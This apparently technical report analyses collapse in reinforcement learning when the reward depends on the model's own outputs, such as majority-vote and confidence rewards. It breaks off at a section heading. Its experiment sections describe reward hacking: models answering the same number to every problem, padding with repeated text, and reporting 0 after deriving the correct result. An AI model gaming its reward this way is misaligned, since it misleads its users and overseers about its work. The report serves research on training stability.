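# When an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour: collapse, oscillation and divergence in learning

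## What it means for a reward to depend on the agent's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent is given a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward on later attempts. The agent may be a robot, a chess program or a language model. For a language model, the situation is usually a question and the action is a written answer. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, written together as θ.

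*Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026), a review, describes the usual convention, in which designers fix the reward function before training and keep it the same from one episode to the next. A chess program, for example, earns one point for a win throughout training. In some other systems, the reward for the same action changes when the agent's policy changes. A language model may earn reward for giving the answer it gives most often, or an answer it has marked as good. A recommender earns clicks from people whose tastes its earlier recommendations have shaped. Such training sometimes settles on a good policy, but it can also get stuck on a bad one, alternate between behaviours indefinitely, or make some learned quantity grow without limit.

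### How reward changes a policy

Write r(s,a) for the reward that action a earns in situation s. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, express what an ordinary agent collects as a sum:

total reward = Σ r(s,a) · d_π(s,a)

Here d_π(s,a) measures how often an agent with policy π meets situation s and takes action a there. Every agent's behaviour affects how much reward it collects, because behaviour determines d_π. For example, a chess program that plays better collects more points, even though each win is still worth the same number of points. This report covers the narrower case in which r itself, the reward for a given action in a given situation, changes with the policy.

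Policy-gradient methods, which train most of the language models discussed below, improve the policy by small steps uphill. For a one-step task such as answering a question, the expected reward is J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) r(a). Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the direction of steepest ascent is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π_θ(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log π_θ(a) ]

where E is an average over actions drawn from the policy. In practice the algorithm samples an answer, finds the change of parameters that would make that answer more likely, and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) carries the derivation through to tasks of many steps, where an assumption comes into view. The terms for the starting situation and for the environment's responses drop out, because neither depends on θ.

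The same textbook explains how to refine this by subtracting a baseline from the reward, as nearly everyone does. The baseline is a number that does not depend on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. The difference between reward and baseline is the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely.

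Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, takes its baseline from the model's own samples. The model writes a group of answers to each question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the algorithm scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four earn the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group gives almost no signal to learn from.

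### When the payment moves

A self-dependent reward, written r(s,a;π), is one whose value for a given action a in state s changes when the agent's policy π changes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use such a reward in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* and motivate it with a self-driving car. If the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers cannot tell which, they treat it the same either way, and careful driving earns more reward. If a whole fleet always drives carefully and everybody knows it, other drivers cut in front of its cars and refuse them right of way. The same cautious manoeuvre on the same road then earns less than it did when the car chose its style at random, because the car's policy is now always careful.

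We can test whether a language model's reward depends on the model's own behaviour by keeping an old answer and scoring it again later in training. A verified reward, which comes from a check outside the model such as a reference answer or a proof checker, gives the same score both times. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares this kind of reward with a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common one in a group of sampled answers to the same problem. Under the majority vote, the answer "12" can score 1 early in training and 0 later because the model now writes "15" more often.

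This distinction is slightly less clear in GRPO, because an answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group even when the reward is verified. A correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 when it is the only correct one of four, and about 0.58 when three of the four are correct. But a correct answer's reward is never below the group's mean, so the update never pushes its probability down, whereas with a majority vote it can when the majority is wrong.

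In some cases the training algorithm computes the reward from the agent's own outputs, as in the majority vote. The simplest example is the agreement reward analysed in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026). It rewards each answer with the probability that another independent sample would match it, which is the answer's own probability under the policy. In other cases the agent grades its own answers, and because one network does both, an update meant to improve the writing also alters the grading. *DeepSeekMath* describes a case in between, where a separate reward model is repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest samples, with 10% of older data mixed in.

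The world can also react to the agent's behaviour, as the other drivers do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning. A bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A related loop can occur even when the rewards are fixed. Many algorithms learn estimates of future reward by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one estimate contains another of the learner's own estimates. The target therefore shifts with every update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats bootstrapping from a neural network that is itself changing as the central difficulty of learning such estimates with deep networks.

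Making a reward depend on the agent's own behaviour can be useful. Zahavy and colleagues show that no fixed reward can express some goals, such as visiting all situations as evenly as possible. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises, but visiting situations evenly may require randomising. A reward that is lower for whatever the agent already does often can express this goal. Designers of language models have long used a milder version. *DeepSeekMath* describes the standard practice in an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, of subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy makes a piece of text more probable than the original model did. This deliberately makes the reward depend on the policy in order to keep the policy close to the original model.

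Self-dependence does, however, change what the usual update achieves. If the reward depends on θ, the product rule gives the gradient a further term:

∇J = E[ r(a;π_θ) ∇log π_θ(a) ] + E[ ∇r(a;π_θ) ]

The added term is the effect of a policy change on the rewards. Standard training leaves it out, and the model of Hwang and Hwang likewise treats the reward as a constant at each step. An example from *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this omission can reduce the agent's reward. An agent chooses between actions a and b, taking a with probability q. The reward is 1/2 − εq for a and 1/2 + εq for b. With ε = 0.2, the average reward is highest at q = 1/4, where a gives 0.45, b gives 0.55 and the average is 0.525. The ordinary update ignores the effect of q on the rewards, so it keeps lowering q because b gives more than a, until q reaches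 0 and both actions give 0.5. Each step would raise the average if the rewards stayed fixed, but because they change with q, the average falls from 0.525 to 0.5. The policy at q = 0 is performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal in the environment its own deployment produces.

### The slope rule

Let x be any quantity that training updates round by round, such as the probability of an answer or an estimate of value. The simplest feedback loop is

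x(t+1) = a + b·x(t)

where a and b are now plain numbers. A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged, here x* = a/(1 − b) as long as b is not 1. Subtracting x* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b. The constant a decides where the fixed point lies and has no say in whether the loop reaches it. Every loop in the table has its fixed point at 2 and starts at 3.

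| b | a | x over the first rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, 2.0625 | settles |
| −0.5 | 3 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625 | settles, alternating sides |
| −1 | 4 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | swings for ever at the same width |
| −1.5 | 5 | 3, 0.5, 4.25, −1.375, 7.0625 | swings ever wider |
| 1.5 | −1 | 3, 3.5, 4.25, 5.375, 7.0625 | runs away |

A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out, which here requires b between −1 and 1. The loops in the last two rows would stay at 2 if they started at exactly 2, but the slightest error grows by half in every round. (With b equal to 1 the loop adds a each time and simply drifts.)

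Real training loops are rarely linear. If x(t+1) = f(x(t)) for some smooth curve f, the slope of f at the fixed point takes the place of b, because the curve is nearly straight close to that point. Suppose an agent gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and each round replaces p with the chance that A wins a vote among three samples, which is 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the slope is 6p(1 − p), which equals 1.5 at the even split and 0 at both ends. From p = 0.55 the loop moves to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737 and on towards 1; from 0.45 it falls towards 0 by steps of the same size. The linear loop with slope 1.5 grew without limit, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so this loop approaches certainty in one answer instead. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the corresponding result for actual training on a majority-vote reward, where the even split is also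 an unstable fixed point.

Whether the loop settles also depends on the learning rate. Suppose each round adds η·g(x) to x, where η is the learning rate and g(x) is the direction and strength of the push. The slope at the fixed point x* is then 1 + η·g′(x*). If the push corrects errors, g′(x*) is negative. When it is −1, for example, a learning rate of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.5 and the loop settles, while a learning rate of 2.5 gives a slope of −1.5 and the loop overshoots further each time. If the push amplifies errors, g′(x*) is positive and the slope exceeds 1 at every learning rate, so smaller steps delay the runaway but don't prevent it.

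With several quantities, the eigenvalues of a matrix of slopes replace b, and all of them must be smaller than 1 in size for the loop to settle. This rule applies only to small disturbances. Further from the fixed point, a curved response can keep the loop in a steady cycle or produce more complicated behaviour. *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) reviews one-line equations of this type whose behaviour ranges from stable points through cycles to apparently random fluctuation.

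Three terms for failure follow from this. Collapse means that the policy concentrates on one or a few outputs and loses accuracy, variety or both. Its typical cause is a slope above 1 at some balanced policy, with the limits on probability bringing the runaway to a halt. Researchers often track it through entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are, which is zero when one output has all the probability. Hwang and Hwang use a blunter criterion for written answers: a problem has collapsed when one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer. Oscillation means that the policy keeps moving between behaviours without settling, as it may when the loop overcorrects. Divergence means that a learned quantity grows without bound, which can happen to a value estimate but not to a probability. (The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability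 distributions, is a separate notion.)

A stable policy is not necessarily a good one. In the voting example, the stable policies are the two collapsed ones, and collapse onto the wrong answer is as stable as collapse onto the right one.

### A bad reward and a moving reward

Reward hacking means earning more of the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It can happen with a fixed reward. If an automatic grader gives higher marks to longer answers, training will produce padding, and a padded answer will earn the same inflated mark whichever policy wrote it. A better grader would remove the fault. Collapse can also happen with a fixed reward; Hwang and Hwang note that entropy also collapses under verified rewards.

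The careful car has the opposite problem. Its reward measures travel time and collisions, which are what its designers care about, and the car does not exploit a flaw in that measure. The reward for careful driving falls because the fleet drives carefully, so correcting the measurement would not help. The outcome of training depends on how strongly other drivers respond, where training starts and how fast the policy changes.

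Many real cases combine the two faults. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when training rewards a model's most probable answer to a question, the probability of that answer tends to 1. If the answer is wrong, the model earns full reward for an error, which is reward hacking. Each update also makes the wrong answer more common among the samples, so it is more likely to win the next vote and be rewarded again.

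## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Training on verified rewards requires a trustworthy answer to every problem, and for hard problems such answers are hard to obtain or do not exist. In 2025 several groups instead tried treating the model's own most common answer as correct. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains the model on the test problems, without their answers. At about the same time, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) proposed nearly the same algorithm in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They called it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) and ran it mainly on ordinary training sets.

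Both methods build on the older observation that when a model answers a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, thirty problems from an American competition for strong school students. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) A vote between two samples, which is no better than a single sample, was right 33% of the time, and a vote among 1,024 samples was right 51% of the time. Training on the vote could in principle raise the accuracy of a single answer to 51%.

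### Sample, vote, reward, update

One round of SRT has four steps.

1. Draw a small batch of problems (16 in most of the experiments).
2. Let the current model write several solutions to each problem (32 in the experiments), and extract the final answer from each.
3. Take the most common answer to each problem as its label, and give every solution the majority-vote reward.
4. Make one policy-gradient update with these rewards, and start again with the updated model.

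The algorithm leaves solutions without a readable final answer out of the vote, and skips the problem if none of the 32 solutions has a readable answer. Voting takes no extra compute, since standard training on mathematics already samples 16 to 64 solutions per problem. TTRL uses the same reward.

Suppose that 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 15, 10 give 12, and the rest give various other answers. The 14 solutions that give 15 earn the reward, even if the right answer is 12.

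### Why the first majority wins

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average update for a problem with two possible answers, A and B, and three samples. Let p be the probability of A, and let training adjust a number z, called the logit, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two answers are equally likely at z = 0, and a higher z favours A. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. A rewarded A therefore contributes 1 − p to the update of z, a rewarded B contributes −p, and the update averages these contributions over the three samples.

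| Samples | Probability | Push on z |
|---|---|---|
| three A | p³ | 1 − p |
| two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| one A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| three B | (1 − p)³ | −p |

To get the average push, multiply the last two columns and add the rows. The two middle rows give 2p²(1 − p)² and −2p²(1 − p)², which cancel. The outer rows leave p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³, or p(1 − p)[p² − (1 − p)²]. The bracket equals 2p − 1, so the average push is

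F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

and each update changes z by the learning rate times F, on average. F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. This raises the probability of whichever answer the model already prefers, an effect that the literature calls sharpening.

At p = 0.6, F is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. With a learning rate of 1, one average update raises p from 0.6 to about 0.612. At p = 0.4, F is −0.048 and p falls to about 0.388. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if A is correct, training makes the model that starts at 0.6 nearly certain of the right answer and the model that starts at 0.4 nearly certain of the wrong one. At this learning rate, the model that starts at 0.6 needs about 22 updates to reach 0.9 and about 100 more to reach 0.99, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

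These are averages, and a run of chance wins can move a closely divided problem past p = 0.5. When p is 0.4, A still wins 35% of three-sample votes. The choice of algorithm matters less. GRPO assigns zero advantage to every sample in a unanimous group, so only split groups contribute to the update, but Ding shows that the average update still depends on p in the same way and is only larger by a factor of √2.

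### Early gains and the later fall

Shafayat and colleagues ran SRT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 AIME problems from earlier years, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on verified rewards. They tested every version on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, an easier American competition, and averaged accuracy over 32 samples per problem.

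On MATH and the older AIME problems, SRT matched the best scores from training on verified rewards. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's on all three training sets. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with verified rewards. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with verified rewards, then fell steeply while the model trained on verified rewards kept improving. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data produced a similar fall.

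When accuracy on DAPO dropped, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence between the trained model and the original both jumped. Training had produced a policy that scored almost perfectly on agreement. After 1,200 steps the model answered 1 to every problem. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), the original model began a sensible derivation, but the collapsed model wrote the word "espionage" and then a boxed 1. On another problem the collapsed model wrote "drained", a boxed 1 and some fragments of computer code.

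Giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal policy for this reward. The vote compares only answers to the same problem, so a model that does this gets the maximum reward on each one without using the question. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so apart from a weak KL penalty, nothing in the training objective keeps the preceding text sensible.

The text does not always become incoherent, however. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem, and because all samples agreed, each earned the full reward. On a problem about preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration, its reasoning reaches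 the correct mass, 68.4 grams, but its final answer is 0. On another, about the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, it derives the right expression and then answers 0. At least in these two examples, the model could still solve the problem but no longer reported the result.

Rahman and colleagues tried the majority-vote reward in mathematics and science on Qwen models and on Llama, Meta's family of models. Only Qwen models with extra mathematical training had lasting gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its training reward rose. Earlier training made a large difference. The researchers took a base version of this Llama model, which had learned only to continue text, and first trained it on examples with written-out reasoning. It then improved under the same reward, and it improved more when they trained it on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical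 text before the examples. The same examples with the reasoning removed did not help, so extra training alone was not enough.

### Rewards for confidence

A vote requires final answers that a program can extract and compare. Several methods avoid this requirement by rewarding a model for its confidence in what it writes. Let a solution have T tokens, y₁ to y_T. At position t, the model has a probability distribution π_t over all possible next tokens, and π_t(y_t) is the probability of the token it wrote.

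The Intuitor method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward called self-certainty. RENT (Prabhudesai and colleagues) rewards low token entropy. EM-RL (Agarwal and colleagues) uses both token entropy and average log-probability, and RLSC (Li and colleagues) uses the probability of the whole solution. He and colleagues bring the formulas together.

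| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | RENT, EM-RL |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | Π π_t(y_t) | RLSC |

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and H is entropy. The sums and the product run over all T positions. If the vocabulary has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 0.69. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and entropy falls to 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 they are 1.61 and 0.06. Negative entropy can never exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

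Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor matches GRPO with verified rewards on mathematics benchmarks and carries over better to writing code. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, after about 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The two results are compatible if the gains come early and the damage later. When comparing confidence rewards with voting, He and colleagues found this pattern.

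### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues first extend the two-answer calculation to any number of answers. They start from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Suppose that the majority answer has probability p and that training maximises this objective completely before the next vote. The majority answer's probability then becomes

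p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which means that each round multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds, and its rival falls from 0.4 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

A real update covers only part of the distance from p to p*. The theorem assumes that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of that distance and that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions p converges to 1, and the gap between p and 1 eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The limiting policy always gives the initial majority answer, but it keeps the original mixture of solutions that lead to that answer, so it would not write "espionage" unless the original model had.

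To check the assumptions, the researchers trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. On one problem, the majority answer started with 12.7% of the samples, more than any other answer. Its share rose to 39% after 10 steps, 91% after 20 and 99.8% after 50. The majority answer did not change on any of the four problems.

The proof covers only the majority vote. For the rewards based on entropy or probability, He and colleagues sketch an argument that a more probable solution gets a higher reward and that the update then makes it even more probable. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, which measures how peaked the distribution is at each position regardless of which token the model wrote, so an improbable solution can get a high reward.

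The formula also helps explain why a KL penalty gives so little protection. In the theorem, the reference policy is reset to the current policy every round, so the penalty limits each step but not the total distance. In practice, designers usually measure the penalty from the original model. With β = 1, the probability of the answer that started at 0.6 would then rise only to 0.80. But He and colleagues used β = 0.005, a typical value, which by the same formula puts the probability within 10⁻⁸⁰ of 1. In their experiment, this penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. A β large enough to give meaningful protection would also restrict useful learning.

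### Five rewards and several ways to fail

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on the DAPO problems with five rewards: the majority vote and the four confidence rewards in the table. They tuned the settings separately for each reward.

Models trained on majority-vote rewards at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of models trained on verified rewards on AIME and AMC. Later, the vote-based reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy fell faster than under verified rewards. Training on self-certainty led to a similarly slow decline, and neither reward caused a full collapse within one pass through the data.

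Rewarding sequence probability made the model confident, but its answers became far too short. The reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so length alone lowers it. If each token has probability 0.9, a 10-token solution gets a reward of 0.35, while a 100-token solution gets about 0.00003.

Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but it rewards padding. The 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.999, the average improves to −0.011. Token entropy has the same weakness, since the next token in a long repetition is easy to predict. Both averaged rewards led the model to fill its answers with repeated text. These failures are ordinary reward hacking. The slow decline under majority voting is harder to fix, because the vote doesn't depend on length or wording.

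Changing the settings mostly changed when the collapse happened. The majority-vote run collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but with 8 it did not collapse during the whole pass through the data. More samples make the vote a more reliable guide to the model's preference, and they also strengthen the push towards it. In the two-answer model with p = 0.6, going from three samples to a very large number raises the average push from 0.048 to 0.24. Reusing old samples for many small updates was even worse, and the most extreme version collapsed within 20 steps. When the researchers combined all the settings that had helped, the run still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

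The experiments by He and colleagues show that collapse is common with small models and long training, but not that it is inevitable and only its timing varies, as they conclude. Training on self-certainty did not collapse with a KL penalty, and it stayed stable whatever the number of samples, although it also improved little. In a majority-vote run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout.

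### What sharpening leaves unexplained

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. In the other three, the favoured answer changed between right and wrong. These results fit the theorem well.

If every problem sharpened towards its initial majority, as in the theorem, accuracy would rise from that of a single sample to that of the majority vote and stay there rather than fall. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, that would be a rise from 33% to 51%. When He and colleagues trained this model with TTRL on the thirty problems together, it reached 68%. The extra 17 points are about five problems, so several wrong majorities must have changed into right ones. Majorities also changed in the collapsed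 SRT model, nearly all of them to 1. The assumption that the majority never changes held for problems trained one at a time, but it fails when many problems train the same network, because majorities can then change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Training a model on one problem can change its answers to others. He and colleagues took six problems on which the model's most confident sample was usually wrong and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Apparently the model became more likely in general to give the answer it already favoured, which helped wherever that answer was correct.

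Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The researchers trained it on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

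They also assembled 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of training every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. He et al. suggest that a small set makes the network memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Ding attributes the effect of the number of problems to the parameters that all problems share, which the next section discusses.

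### Collapse as a forecast

How long a model can train this way before it collapses may indicate its quality. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples whose vote-based reward equals the verified one. It approaches zero when, for nearly every problem, all samples give the same wrong answer, because each sample then earns a reward of 1 where the verified reward would be 0.

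They measured the Model Collapse Step for seven models from three families and separately trained each model on verified rewards. The models that took longer to collapse gained more from the verified rewards. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between a model's accuracy with one attempt and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, with settings chosen to make this happen sooner. The whole test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on verified rewards.

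Seven models is a small sample, and the number of steps depends on the settings, so only models tested under the same settings can be compared. He and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the correct answer. Someone without an answer key would have to watch for another sign, such as the step at which the votes become unanimous.

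Larger models were not more stable in these experiments. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, as did a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama compared with its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Prior training on worked solutions helped more, which is consistent with what Rahman and colleagues found. No model in this comparison of sizes and training stages had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger systems that leading companies train.

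### Ways to keep the gains

Supporters of these methods can accept that long training ends badly and still want the early improvement. They have several ways to keep it besides exploration bonuses.

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to preserve most of the gain. The method requires some correct answers, which may be hard to get in the fields where people want to train without them. It also doesn't raise the peak, which on DAPO was well below the accuracy reached with verified rewards.

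Training on a small test set can make stopping unnecessary. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, SRT soon reached near-complete agreement and then stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the training signal runs out once all samples for each problem agree. Training was also stable on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved as well. But in the SRT experiments the benefit over taking a vote of the untrained model's answers was modest. Training also makes the samples agree on the answers that are still wrong, so a user can no longer treat disagreement among them as a warning.

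For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select without an answer key by using the size of the majority. The model trained on this subset for three passes without collapsing, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with verified rewards. They caution that it could still collapse with longer training. The method also leaves out the hard problems, where the model has the most to learn.

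Another remedy is to take the vote only once. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem, stored the results and trained against these fixed labels, so the reward no longer depended on the current policy. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, with similar accuracy. However, the labels cannot improve as the model does, and fixing them does not guarantee stability. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues drew one set of samples for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from it. Agreement with the stored votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. That test reused the original solutions as well as the labels, whereas Shafayat and colleagues sampled new solutions at every step.

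Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, look for a second opinion within the model. In their first method each problem has a paraphrase, with the same mathematics in different words. The model answers both versions, and the majority answer to one serves as the label for the other. In their second method the labels come from a teacher, a running average of the model's past versions:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

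The weight α rises to 1 during training, so the teacher follows the model quickly at first and hardly changes at the end. In a combined method, the teacher votes on the paraphrase. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH collection. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500 is a sample of MATH test problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
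|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Verified rewards | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Paraphrase | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Combined | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three methods beat the plain majority vote on the first three tests, and on GSM8K they also beat verified rewards. On AIME 2024, the hardest test, all three do slightly worse than the plain vote, but a gap of 2.5 points is less than one of the test's thirty problems. Zhang and colleagues report more stable training than with earlier self-rewarding methods.

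They acknowledge that the paraphrase labels still come from the current policy and may depend on the quality of the rewording. A careless paraphrase can change the problem and so supply a wrong label. Paraphrasing can also make the constant answer harder to reach, but that answer remains an optimal policy, because a model that answers 0 to every problem also answers 0 to every paraphrase. The slow teacher similarly delays the feedback from the model's answers to its labels, but if the model drifts towards one answer while the teacher is still being updated, the teacher's votes will drift the same way.

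## Why training on many problems at once can cancel errors or spread them

The sharpening theorem treats each problem as if it had its own network. In practice one network answers every problem, and each update sums contributions from a whole batch. Two papers from October 2026 examine the consequences, and their results seem to conflict. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang find that the errors in majority-vote labels largely cancel across a batch. Ding finds that training on many problems can amplify a slight bias towards one answer until the model gives that answer to every problem.

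### How little a problem's own label matters

Each problem contributes a vector to the update. This vector is the sum, over the problem's sampled answers, of each answer's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The update for a batch is the sum of these vectors. Switching from a verified reward to a majority vote changes the vectors only for problems where the majority is wrong.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much a problem's own vector affects the model's output on that problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along the problem's own vector had only 1.7 to 1.9 times the effect of a step along another problem's vector. Since a batch contains many other problems, their vectors' combined effect is much larger. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own vector accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, on all three models they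 checked.

They then took the 76 problems in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base whose majority answer was wrong. Training on any one of these problems alone, with the majority vote as the reward, should make its correct answer less likely. But the update from the whole batch made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them, and almost all of the improvement came from the other problems. This may be how TTRL made single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 more accurate than a vote among 64 samples from the model before TTRL training. That vote was right 66.4% of the time.

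### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let V be the update from verified rewards and M the update from majority votes on the same samples. Wilson and colleagues write

M = (1 − β)·V + E

where E is perpendicular to V. The number β measures shrinkage, the fraction of the verified update that the vote fails to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of V, written R, measures misdirection. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection changes where the parameters go.

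The size of E depends on how vectors add. A hundred vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 100 if they all point the same way, and of length 10 if they are all perpendicular. In general, for B vectors of typical length s and average alignment ρ,

length² = B·s²·[1 + (B − 1)·ρ]

The length grows like √B when ρ = 0, but any positive ρ makes it grow in proportion to B once B is well above 1/ρ. Verified updates have a positive ρ because a change that helps with one problem often helps with others. Label errors are coherent if their vectors also share a direction, and incoherent otherwise.

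If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, applying the formula to the errors and to the verified vectors gives

R² = ε·(s_e/s_v)²·[1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)·ρ_v]

where e marks the errors and v the verified vectors. The table uses illustrative values: 30% of labels wrong, errors as long as the verified vectors, and ρ_v = 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | R with incoherent errors (ρ_e = 0) | R with coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
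|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Larger batches average out incoherent errors, even though nearly a third of the labels are wrong, but coherent errors leave a minimum error of 0.30 here however large the batch is.

Random errors that flip fewer than half of the rewards shorten the average update but don't change its direction. If each verified reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)·r + ε. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant ε, so the average update is (1 − 2ε)·V, where V is the average update without flips. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update is 40% as long.

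### The comparison on five models

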